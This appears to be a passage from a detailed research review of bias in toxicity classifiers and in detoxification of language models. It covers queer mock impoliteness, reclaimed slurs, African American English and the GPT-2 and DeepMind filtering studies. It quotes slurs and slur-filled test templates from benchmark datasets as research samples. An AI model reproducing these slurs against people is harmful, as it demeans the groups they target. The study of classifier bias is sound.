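In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for the Twitter accounts of prominent US drag queens and of white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

Dias Oliva and colleagues draw their explanation from linguists who study queer speech. LGBTQ people often trade insults that neither side means, a practice called "mock impoliteness", which the researchers describe as a way of coping with hostility. Drag queens call one form of it "reading". The insults build solidarity and prepare people for real insults from outsiders. A classifier that scores each tweet separately detects the rudeness but doesn't account for the relationship that makes it friendly.

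Perspective was trained to spot rude comments, so it may give a low score to a white nationalist who argues in polite language that some people don't belong in a country. The drag queens' high scores and the white nationalists' low ones may therefore be two separate errors, and comparing accounts doesn't show how common either one is. Measuring that requires people to label individual posts, ideally people who know the community.

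### How much depends on the author

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected labels of this kind. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who list non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. From these they picked tweets that used a slur in an apparently harmless way but were rated highly toxic by Detoxify, a public classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data. They replaced the slurs with blanks to get 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled each template with each of eight slurs, including "queer", "dyke", "sissy" and "tranny", to produce 872 sentences.

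Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, labelled the sentences, with two assigned to each. They judged whether each sentence was harmful, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author was an outsider. They rated 15.5% of the sentences harmful when written by an insider and 82.4% when written by an outsider.

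These two figures imply a limit on the accuracy of any text-only classifier. If 100 such sentences were each posted once by an insider and once by an outsider, the right answer would depend on the author for about 67 of them. The classifier has to give both posts of a sentence the same score, so it would get at least 67 of the 200 posts wrong, however good its training data were.

However, part of the gap comes from the instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators a list of criteria for harm, and most of them, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, counted only if an outsider had written the post. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, applied to everyone. The annotators still judged some insiders' posts harmful, mostly ones that applied the slur to other people.

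### Telling a model who wrote the post

Large language models can take information about the author into account if the prompt includes it. Dorn and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA 2 and a model from Mistral, along with Perspective and Detoxify, which received only the text. The three language models judged each post under three conditions. The first prompt contained the definition of harm and the post. The second added whether an insider or an outsider had written the post, and the third added four worked examples with explanations.

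The study reports precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful), recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table shows results for posts attributed to insiders. The last column is an estimate derived from precision, recall and the share of posts that were harmful (15.5%).

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
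|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, post only | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.30 | about 81% |
| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.47 | about 37% |
| LLaMA 2, post only | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.31 | about 70% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.53 | about 21% |
| Mistral, post only | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.36 | about 38% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | about 11% |

A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.27, so GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 did barely better than that when they saw only the post. Simply stating that the author was an insider helped little. GPT-3.5 rose to 0.39, the best result in this condition, while LLaMA 2 slipped to 0.30. The worked examples made a real difference for both models, but Mistral became lenient across the board and missed nearly three quarters of the harmful posts. (The paper's conclusion says that F1 fell by an average of 19.8%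 when the models knew the author was an insider, which does not match its own results.)

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 made better use of the information when the author was an outsider. Without any examples, their recall rose from 0.64 and 0.54 to about 0.80. They had apparently learned the rule against outsiders using slurs but not the exception for insiders. Perspective and Detoxify missed more than half of the posts that were harmful when written by an outsider, so making them less sensitive to protect insiders would let even more abuse through.

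The study's lowest scores, which need careful reading, came from 464 sentences in which both annotators thought the wording itself showed that the author was an insider, for example through the phrase "some of us". No model scored above 0.24 on these sentences, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models do worst when the author's identity is clearest. Cohen's *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from Dorn's own institute, restates this as models being "right less than 24% of the time".

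An F1 of 0.24 depends heavily on how many posts are harmful, and it isn't the same as 24% accuracy. The recall figures for this subset are all multiples of one fifteenth, and together with the reported precision they imply that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. With so few, even a modest number of false alarms greatly lowers precision.

By the same calculation as in the table, GPT-3.5 flagged about 59% of the harmless sentences in this subset when given only the post, compared with 81% in the full set. LLaMA 2 flagged about 45%, compared with 70%. The models seem to have flagged harmless sentences less often when the wording identified the author as an insider, but still far too often for a moderation system.

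Dorn and colleagues have stronger evidence that the models react to particular words. Every template appears with every slur, so they could calculate how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of slur alone. That choice explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model saw only the post, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The share for the models fell as the prompt gave more context.

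To make the test hard, the researchers kept only tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so the results can't show how often classifiers flag reclaimed slurs in general. The three language models are also old, and newer ones may handle the same prompts better.

### Tests on other sentences

HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, consists of short sentences that were each written to test one ability of a classifier, rather than selected by a classifier's score. It pairs hateful uses of a slur with harmless ones. For example, a classifier should flag "That's only natural for a queer like you" and pass "We fought hard for queer rights".

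*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the original tests by Röttger and colleagues of two language models fine-tuned to detect hate speech and two commercial moderation services. All four flagged most of the harmless reclaimed slurs as hateful. Their accuracy on these cases ranged from roughly 18% to 40%, and the commercial services did worst.

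The same four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of swearing for emphasis but few slurs used in solidarity. This would be the same shortage of harmless examples that caused the trouble with "gay". It can't fully explain the difference, since Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers trained on other data do flag harmless swearing.

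Sabadin and colleagues also ran HateCheck on newer systems. The smallest, a guard model released in 2025 with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases. That is better than the 2021 systems, but the comparison is rough because its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and its training data may have included HateCheck's public sentences. Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in the argument, since all three are affiliated with a company that sells moderation software based on behaviour rather than vocabulary.

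Reclaimed slurs are a small part of queer vocabulary. For *SLAyiNG* (2025), Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing more than 500 queer slang terms from Reddit posts, film and television subtitles, and podcasts. They ran two classifiers on these sentences with the usual cut-off of 0.5. The classifier that helps filter Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, flagged 7.81% of the sentences. HateBERT, a model trained to catch implicit hate, flagged 31.16%.

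Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some without slurs scored just as high. Examples include "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly, and "drag family", a group of performers who support one another. "Cunty" also scored high, although in this slang it's a compliment. Many of these terms come from Black and Latine drag communities. Language models trained on 25 text collections were worse at predicting slang from these communities than other queer slang, so these speakers may lose coverage because of both their dialect and their slang.

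Veloso and colleagues don't report how often the two classifiers flag similar sentences without queer slang, so the percentages are error rates rather than measures of bias. The researchers also left out 121 sentences by apparent insiders because they weren't sure the sentences were harmless. These are probably among the hardest cases, so the set may understate the problem.

The researchers also compared how well the language models predicted the slang with how strongly they favoured anti-queer stereotypes on a separate test. Models with fewer stereotypes tended to predict the slang worse, but the correlation was only −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no link at all. When the researchers trained one small model further on the slang sentences, it showed less stereotyping of every group tested.

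### Disagreement within the group

Even a classifier with access to every author's identity would need a rule about who may use which words. In *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (2025), Chance and Chang asked 12 Black Twitter users about the n-word as a reclaimed term. Eleven agreed that insiders should be free to use it, although five didn't use it themselves. Ten said that outsiders should never use it.

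The twelve participants, all in their twenties, disagreed about who counts as an insider. Some thought the word belongs to African Americans, because it was used against them in particular, while others included the whole African diaspora. They also disagreed about whether insiders should use the word when outsiders are present. One wrote that it "should only be used by and in the company of Black folks", which is impossible to ensure on a public platform. Such a small, young group can't represent Black Twitter users, but their disagreement shows there isn't one settled rule for a developer to copy.

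Chance and Chang also found that changing only the spelling of the word strongly affected a tweet's Detoxify score. This is further evidence that the classifier relies on the word itself more than on its context. Users who have learned this can respell the word to avoid unfair removal, but people posting abuse can also evade removal this way.

The annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues also disagreed, giving the same answer 83% of the time when they assumed an insider had written the post and 69.5% when they assumed an outsider had. The researchers removed 88 cases in which one annotator said "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the models were not tested on the most disputed cases.

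An annotator may also be an insider for one slur but an outsider for another. Of the four annotators who described their identities, all identified with "queer", two with "dyke" and one with "tranny". People also can't reliably tell from a sentence whether its author is an insider. When Veloso and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to judge this, the volunteers' agreement with the lead researcher was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

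### Whether a language model may produce reclaimed terms

Whether a language model should produce reclaimed slurs is a separate question from how software should treat people's use of them. In their work on detoxification, Welbl and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't produce them, because it has no identity. If the right to use such a word comes from belonging to the group, a language model can't have that right.

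The argument is persuasive when a chatbot speaks for itself. The annotators judged 82.4% of the test sentences harmful if an outsider said them, and they would presumably object to many of them from a machine. Ten of the 12 Black Twitter users thought outsiders should never use the n-word. A chatbot also rarely has information about who is reading. Veloso and colleagues cite a study in which queer participants felt more social presence from a language model that used queer slang, but that doesn't mean they would welcome slurs from it, and other users might find even the slang presumptuous.

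But language models also handle text that someone else wrote:

- **Understanding.** A user who describes an evening out with friends and calls them "dykes" needs a model that reads the word as affectionate. The model can reply without repeating it.
- **Quoting.** A historian who asks for a passage from an interview with an activist needs the activist's actual words. Replacing them would falsify the source.
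- **Translating.** A translator has to find a word with a similar history and tone in the other language. A neutral term would lose the defiance, and an ordinary insult could turn pride into hatred.
- **Editing.** A poet who asks for help with punctuation has already chosen the words and remains their author.

In the last three cases the model outputs the slur but doesn't itself use it to describe anyone. Annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues made a similar distinction for human writers. They were less likely to judge an outsider's post harmful if it quoted a slur, discussed the word, recalled an incident or answered someone else's abuse. They were also more often unsure about such posts, so quoting a slur doesn't always excuse it.

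These exceptions can be abused. Someone could ask a chatbot to polish a message meant to harass a neighbour, or falsely claim to belong to a group, which the chatbot can't check. But the user's identity often matters less than the task. Sharpening an attack on a named person is harmful whoever asks for it, while fixing the commas in a memoir usually isn't. A chatbot can often judge the task from the conversation, which provides more context than the single tweet a classifier scores.

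As with AAE, the damage depends on the stage at which developers detoxify the model. Removing reclaimed slurs from the training text makes the model worse at understanding people who use them, while a crude output filter would block the historian's quotation and the poet's corrected poem. Developers have strong reasons to keep a chatbot from calling people slurs, but those reasons don't justify training a model that can't understand the words.

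## The 2021 test of four detoxification methods on GPT-2

Developers use a toxicity classifier's scores indirectly, to pick training text or adjust a language model's word choices, so bias in the classifier might not carry over to the model. In 2021, Xu and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether it does. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, and every method damaged the model's continuations of African American English (AAE) more than its continuations of mainstream English.

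### The four methods

Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. To define toxicity for all four methods, they used Civil Comments, a set of forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had labelled. Xu's team left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had marked toxic, because the raters disagreed too much about them.

The simplest method, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), continues GPT-2's training on nontoxic comments only. A network that trains on one kind of text tends to get worse at others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and DAPT is meant to use this effect to make the model forget insults. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on nontoxic web pages, its probability of toxicity on nontoxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. But nothing in the procedure limits the forgetting to insults, so the model can also forget a dialect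 if the new training text contains little of it.

The second method, the plug and play language model (PPLM), leaves the weights alone. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, instead change the numbers that GPT-2 stores about the text so far, which feed into all its later predictions. For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal state how toxic the text is.
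2. The program calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would reduce the toxicity estimate fastest, and shifts them that way. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 recalculates its next-token probabilities from the altered numbers, and the program draws a token.

All this makes PPLM slow. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2.

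Steering alone soon produces gibberish, so Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. One penalises changes that move the next-token probabilities far from the originals. The other blends the steered and original probabilities. It raises each steered probability to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, raises the original to one minus that power, and multiplies the two. Blending does little to restore the probability of any particular word. If steering cuts a word's probability from 1% to 0.01%, blending with a power of 0.9 raises it only to about 0.016% before rescaling.

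The third method reweights the next-token probabilities directly. In *GeDi* (2020), Krause, Gotmare and colleagues use a second, smaller language model as a guide. The guide can predict text in two modes, as if the text were toxic or as if it were nontoxic. Comparing the two predictions for a word gives the probability *q* that the text is nontoxic if that word comes next. Starting from even odds, a word that is nine times as likely in nontoxic mode gets a *q* of 0.9, while a word with odds of 3 to 7 gets 0.3. If GPT-2 on its own gives the word a probability *p*, the new probability is proportional to

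p × q^ω

where ω (omega) sets the strength of detoxification. The table shows how heavily GeDi penalises the word with a *q* of 0.3 relative to the word with 0.9.

| Strength (ω) | Relative penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 59,049-fold |
| 30 (the default) | about 206 trillion-fold |

At strength 10, even if GPT-2 gave the second word 1,000 times the probability of the first, GeDi would still make the first 59 times as likely as the second. Differences between neighbouring words are usually smaller than in this example, because GeDi averages its evidence over the whole text so far. That may be why Krause and colleagues found such a high default strength useful. They also remove many of the lowest-scoring candidate words.

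The fourth method, output filtering, is the easiest to add to an existing system. GPT-2 writes ten continuations, and the program returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic. This fails when nearly everything the model writes is toxic. If each continuation of a toxic prompt has a 95% chance of being toxic, all ten will be toxic 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that filtering did poorly on toxic prompts.

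Filtering can also remove a topic that the classifier doesn't score as toxic, because the filter returns the lowest-scoring continuation instead of applying a threshold. Suppose half of a model's continuations mention a gay character, all the continuations are harmless, and the classifier always scores those with a gay character slightly higher. The filter will then return one of them only if all ten continuations mention a gay character, which happens about one time in 1,000. This case is extreme, but Borkan and colleagues had found that even an improved version of Perspective came close to it with harmless sentences containing "gay".

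### Two sets of tweets

To compare the dialects fairly, Xu and colleagues used the same messages in AAE and mainstream English, taken from a collection that Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) built for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. Groenwold and colleagues picked tweets of at least 15 words that the Blodgett model placed in the African American category with at least 99.9% confidence. They removed hashtags and emoji and paid crowdworkers to translate the tweets into mainstream English, which gave them 2,019 pairs. They then had AAE speakers check 156 of the pairs. Native speakers judged that 90% kept the original meaning, and people who switch between the dialects judged that 95% did.

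Xu and colleagues searched Twitter for 26 identity terms, including "lesbian", "trans", "latina", "jews" and "muslim". They removed tweets that Perspective scored as toxic and picked 1,000 of the rest at random. They also used Perspective to sort the paired tweets into toxic and nontoxic sets.

They then measured each detoxified model's perplexity on all these tweets, leaving out output filtering, which can't affect it.

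### The perplexity results

As intended, detoxification made GPT-2 much worse at predicting toxic tweets. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting nontoxic tweets in mainstream English, and much worse at predicting nontoxic tweets in AAE and tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

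PPLM cut the typical probability of the word that actually came next to 48% of its former value on mainstream tweets and to 23% on tweets with identity terms. These reductions raise the loss per token by 0.74 and 1.46 respectively, a difference of 0.72.

PPLM probably alters the model's internal state in a way that makes the rest of the tweet harder to predict, as well as the identity terms. Over a tweet of 20 tokens, a difference of 0.72 per token adds up to about 14. For a single word such as "gay" to account for all of that, PPLM would have to make the word about 1.7 million times less likely, on top of the general damage.

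Stronger detoxification widened the gap in GPT-2's perplexity between dialects. Without detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE tweets as on mainstream tweets. When Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to about 400. They report that the gap also widened with strength for the other techniques.

The perplexity ratio of 400 sounds worse than it is, partly because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. Raising *q* to the power ω multiplies its logarithm by ω, so the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to ω. If ω is high enough, even a slight difference in how the guide scores two dialects will produce an enormous ratio. The gap in loss between AAE and mainstream tweets grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 per token. That is still a severe drop in coverage, but the ratio would be very different at other values of ω.

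The strength setting also affects GeDi's other perplexity results. At the default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison. This was arguably generous to GeDi, since its predictions at the default were useless for every kind of tweet, but it also means that the main perplexity comparison describes a much milder version of GeDi than its developers recommend.

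### What crowdworkers made of the output

A model can have very high perplexity on human text and still write well, because perplexity measures how well it predicts the words a person wrote, and other continuations may also be good. Xu and colleagues therefore also had people judge the models' output. They cut tweets in half and used the first halves as prompts, 50 in AAE and 50 in mainstream English. The models added 30 tokens to each. Crowdworkers saw a prompt with two continuations, one from ordinary GPT-2 and one from a randomly chosen detoxified version. They chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the prompt, and which was closer to it in style. Three workers judged each example.

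The workers found all the detoxified versions less toxic than ordinary GPT-2, but all except DAPT less fluent. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant. On AAE prompts, quality was even lower by every measure. Relevance dropped the most, with workers preferring GeDi over ordinary GPT-2 only half as often as on mainstream prompts.

In one published example, the AAE prompt describes confronting a man for disrespecting a woman and ends with "I told him I might be a Virgin". GeDi's continuation was incoherent: "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". When given the mainstream version of the prompt, GeDi wrote an unpleasant but readable clause about what the woman shouldn't wear.

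Krause and colleagues had reported that GeDi reduced toxicity without harming quality. Their raters scored its text at 3.44 out of 4 for linguistic quality, compared with 3.23 for GPT-2. This finding and that of Xu and colleagues can both be right, because the tests differed. Krause and colleagues steered a version of GPT-2 more than four times as large and always took its most likely next word, whereas Xu and colleagues drew at random from the 50 most likely. Krause and colleagues also took their prompts from the same source of online comments that had trained the guide, and they asked raters about linguistic quality, not relevance. Their test alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect a problem with AAE.

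Ordinary GPT-2 was already worse at AAE. When Groenwold and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the quality of its continuations of paired tweets, 54.5% preferred the mainstream continuation and 32.8% the AAE one. The detoxified models were therefore compared with a weaker baseline on AAE prompts, yet they still did worse against it than on mainstream prompts.

Still, 50 prompts per dialect is a small sample. If each prompt went to just one of the four methods, every method had only 12 or 13 prompts in each dialect. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether any of the workers spoke AAE. They blame biased toxicity labels partly on crowdworkers who don't know the dialect, and such workers could also misjudge the fluency or style of an AAE continuation. The gap was widest in relevance, which is probably easier for an outsider to judge.

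### Slurs, sorting and subject matter

The paired tweets differ in more than dialect. Groenwold and colleagues told their translators to replace the n-word but keep other swearing, so the AAE tweets can contain a word that their mainstream versions never do. In the prompt about the disrespectful man, for example, the AAE version calls him the n-word variant that ends in "a", and the mainstream version calls him "this guy". Any detoxified model will assign that word a low probability, and its presence in a prompt may disrupt everything that follows. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of AAE grammar and spelling. Repeating it without the pairs that contain the word would have helped separate the two.

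Ordinary GPT-2 has no trouble with the word, AAE speakers use it without hostility, and a model should arguably be able to continue their sentences, so a failure limited to this word would still be a harm. But whether the problem is one word or the whole dialect matters for the remedy, because fixing how a model handles one word is much easier than restoring a dialect.

Sorting the tweets with Perspective adds another uncertainty, because Perspective gives AAE inflated toxicity scores. Xu and colleagues describe their AAE test set as the counterparts of the nontoxic mainstream tweets, but it is unclear whether the AAE versions also had to score as nontoxic. If they did, Perspective will have excluded many harmless AAE tweets, leaving those a toxicity classifier rates least toxic, and the study would understate the damage. If only the mainstream versions had to pass, the AAE set may include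 tweets with high toxicity scores, and the comparison would overstate the damage to language that everyone agrees is harmless.

The identity-mention tweets raise fewer doubts on this point, since all of them had to pass Perspective. But they have no matched counterparts, because Xu and colleagues compared real tweets about minorities with crowdworkers' translations of unrelated tweets. The two sets surely differ in topic and style, which could explain some of the difference between 2.1 and 4.3. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian", or "gay" for "straight", in the same tweets would have been a better test.

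### Did biased labels cause the damage?

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. The way comments are sampled and rated causes too many comments in AAE or about minorities to be labeled toxic, so each detoxification method suppresses such language. DAPT trains on nontoxic comments that contain too little of it. The classifiers used in PPLM and filtering, and the model that guides GeDi, score it as toxic and steer the output away from it. Because four different methods produced the same pattern, Xu and colleagues argue that the data is at fault and that other methods trained on such labels would have the same problem.

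This account is well supported for identity terms. Raters in Civil Comments had judged comments that mention homosexuality toxic far more often than other comments. Dropping the disputed comments may have worsened this imbalance. A harmless remark about gay people would have been removed from the nontoxic examples if one rater in eight flagged it, and raters probably flag such remarks by mistake more often than remarks about football.

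The evidence that biased labels caused the damage is weaker for AAE. The best evidence of such bias comes from collections of tweets, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often raters called AAE toxic in Civil Comments. If forum comments contain hardly any AAE, scarcity alone could cause much of the damage. DAPT would make the model worse at predicting AAE simply because the dialect no longer appears in the training text. GeDi could penalise it as well, since a word that is rare in the guide's training data in both modes tends to get a *q* near 0.5. At strength 10, GeDi would favour a familiar polite word with a *q* of 0.9 over that word by a factor of 357, even if nobody had ever labelled the unfamiliar word toxic.

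Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, attributing some of the rise in perplexity to the shift from forum comments to tweets, which affects mainstream English too. Comparing the dialects removes the shared part of this effect, but AAE tweets may well differ more from forum comments than mainstream tweets do.

The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations with a control experiment, such as training GPT-2 further on a random selection of comments, toxic ones included. If performance on AAE had dropped just as much, the toxicity labels would not be the cause. This matters in practice because better labels would not help much if the training data contain too little AAE.

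### Having to switch dialects

The paired tweets happen to simulate an AAE speaker switching to mainstream English because a model handles the dialect badly. The mainstream version of a tweet is roughly what its author might have written after switching. In the crowdworker test, GeDi's continuation beat ordinary GPT-2's for relevance twice as often when the prompt was the mainstream version. A user who noticed the difference would have a good reason to stop writing to the model in AAE.

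Xu and colleagues call this pressure a microaggression, a small slight that can do psychological harm. They also worry that a system that works only in mainstream English leads other people to wrongly see AAE as incorrect English, and that it can reinforce technology companies' belief that AAE speakers aren't important customers. They add that the stigma of having one's identity avoided can have lasting effects on health.

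Xu and colleagues predicted these harms but didn't observe any users. They also tested GPT-2, which only continues text, whereas people mostly use language models to answer questions or carry out tasks. A chatbot may understand a question in AAE but answer in mainstream English, which some users would find normal and others alienating. It is still plausible that people will adapt their language, because they readily rephrase requests that a machine has misunderstood. Detoxification would add to an existing incentive to do so, since Groenwold and colleagues had found that GPT-2 produced better continuations for mainstream tweets before anyone detoxified it.

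Xu and colleagues expect similar failures beyond detoxification, whenever developers steer a model with biased labels. For instance, a company that steers its chatbot towards positive sentiment might use a classifier that rates text about some racial groups as more negative. The chatbot would then mention those groups less.

### Later tests

Two other teams soon found the same general pattern. Welbl and colleagues report that detoxification raised loss more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, although coverage can fall sharply even when the difference in loss is small. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) reused the list of 26 identity terms to count how often a model's own output mentions minorities.

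Their detoxification method needs no toxicity classifier while the model is writing. They gave GPT-2 highly toxic prompts and trained a smaller version of it on the resulting text. When the ordinary model writes, the program takes its ten most likely next tokens and favours those to which the smaller, toxic model gives a low probability. The table shows how often identity terms appeared, alongside the average Perspective toxicity score (out of 100) on toxic prompts.

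| Model | Identity terms, creative-writing prompts | Identity terms, toxic prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.030% | 0.151% | 49.2 |
| PPLM | 0.000% | 0.048% | 46.0 |
| Self-detoxification | 0.014% | 0.082% | 26.1 |

*Leashing the Inner Demons* describes the percentages as shares of outputs that contain a listed word. But with 5,000 outputs per condition, 0.014% would be less than one output, so they are more likely shares of words. Either way, PPLM removed about two thirds of the identity terms on toxic prompts while hardly reducing toxicity. The new method nearly halved toxicity and removed slightly less than half of the terms. Evidently, the amount of toxicity a method removes doesn't determine how many identity terms it removes.

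Some of the lost mentions would have been abusive, since GPT-2 often responds to a toxic prompt about Jews or Muslims with abuse. The losses on the creative-writing prompts are more worrying because those prompts are mostly innocent, and PPLM eliminated the terms there completely. PPLM's output was also very repetitive in this experiment, which leaves less room for any uncommon word. The new method doesn't use a classifier, but it starts from toxic prompts that Perspective selected, so the bias in the labels may still have affected it.

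Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, took the side effects as a reason to reduce toxicity and bias together. They cite DExperts, which reduced GPT-2's toxicity more than any other method they compared but made its portrayals of different groups more unequal. Their own system adjusts a small set of the model's weights during text generation to make toxic words less likely and to even out the probabilities of words associated with different groups. If the text becomes too unpredictable, as measured by perplexity, the system starts again and adjusts fewer layers.

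That last rule could help AAE. GPT-2 predicts the dialect less accurately even before detoxification, so the system would presumably reduce the strength of detoxification sooner on AAE text. But the system relies on the PPLM classifier to detect toxicity, so it would inherit whatever that classifier has learned about AAE, and the rule would only partly compensate for it.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good output, is another way to detoxify a model. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) reports results for prompts about many groups. Its detoxified model kept perplexity close to GPT-2's for every category except religion, and did better than DAPT in every category. This is encouraging for identity terms, but good results on prompts about African Americans don't show that the model can handle prompts written in African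 American English.

GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and Xu and colleagues didn't test preference training, which produces much of the politeness of today's chatbots. Larger models were trained on far more AAE and may keep more of it after detoxification. But preference training has a similar weakness, because it also relies on a model to pick the better text. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents cases in which reward models reversed their ranking of two answers when the text changed from mainstream English to AAE.

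## DeepMind's 2021 test of filtering training data by toxicity score

Xu and colleagues detoxified a model that had already learned from toxic text. In September 2021, Welbl and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested what happens when developers keep such text out of the training data. They trained a language model on web pages, then retrained it from scratch on three filtered versions of the same data, each without the pages that Perspective scored above some threshold. The filtered models produced less toxic text, but they were worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline was largest for text about women and ethnic minorities and text in AAE.

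### Three thresholds

The model has 1.4 billion parameters, about four times as many as the GPT-2 that Xu and colleagues used. Its training data was C4, a public collection of about 365 million web documents. Welbl and colleagues made three filtered versions of C4 by removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection respectively. Each training run took about five days on 128 of Google's specialised chips.

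These thresholds are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. For each of those, the filter at 0.2 also removed about 24 documents with lower scores, and the filter at 0.05 removed about 130. After the correction described earlier for the share of toxic text, a Perspective score of 0.05 means that a text has about a 0.3% probability of being toxic, even in a collection where 5% of texts are toxic.

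Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that a website moderating comments should use a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9, because the classifier is unsure about documents with middling scores. They add that Jigsaw optimised its corrections for bias at the higher scores, so a low threshold may undo some of those corrections. The results of Borkan and colleagues for harmless sentences containing "gay" also suggest this.

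### Less toxicity, by Perspective's count

Welbl and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the training data unchanged. The first, output filtering, generates up to four continuations and scores each with a separate toxicity classifier. It returns the first continuation that scores below 0.01 or, if none does, the lowest-scoring of the four. The second, PPLM, steers the model's internal state away from toxic text during generation. The table shows the probability of toxicity, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column shows results for text generated without a prompt.

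| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

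The output filter beat the strictest training filter on every measure, although it needs no retraining and leaves the model's knowledge intact. The comparison favoured the training filters because they selected text using Perspective, which was also used to score the results. The output filter used a different classifier, which Welbl and colleagues had trained on Civil Comments.

Welbl and colleagues report that combining all three methods improved on the best earlier result, GPT-2 with PPLM, 6-fold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on non-toxic ones. The 17-fold figure is 0.17 divided by 0.01, and because the 0.01 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 34.

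The earlier result also came from a 2020 paper, scored with the version of Perspective running at the time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the published output of a detoxification method that was only a few months old. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, though the text had not changed. Comparisons between the models that Welbl and colleagues tested themselves should be more reliable than comparisons with older papers.

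Human annotators found that the methods reduced toxicity. Welbl and colleagues had a pool of 49 paid annotators rate 300 continuations per method, with at least three ratings for each continuation, and the average human rating fell roughly in line with the average Perspective score. The annotators also saw almost no loss of quality. The share of continuations that fitted their prompt changed by at most four percentage points, and the shares that were grammatical and comprehensible changed by one.

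This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, whose crowdworkers found most detoxified text less fluent, but the two studies collected ratings differently. Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive output before anyone rated it, and their annotators judged each continuation separately, whereas Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers chose between two. Welbl and colleagues also took the prompts for their quality ratings from web pages, so the ratings don't measure quality on AAE.

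### What every reader pays

Filtering made the model worse at predicting text of all kinds. The table gives the loss on held-out C4 documents, overall and by Perspective score. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must guess a missing word from the wider passage. The bottom row shows a smaller model that Welbl and colleagues trained on all of C4 for comparison.

| Model | All | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 and over | LAMBADA |
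|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Filter at 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 2.49 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
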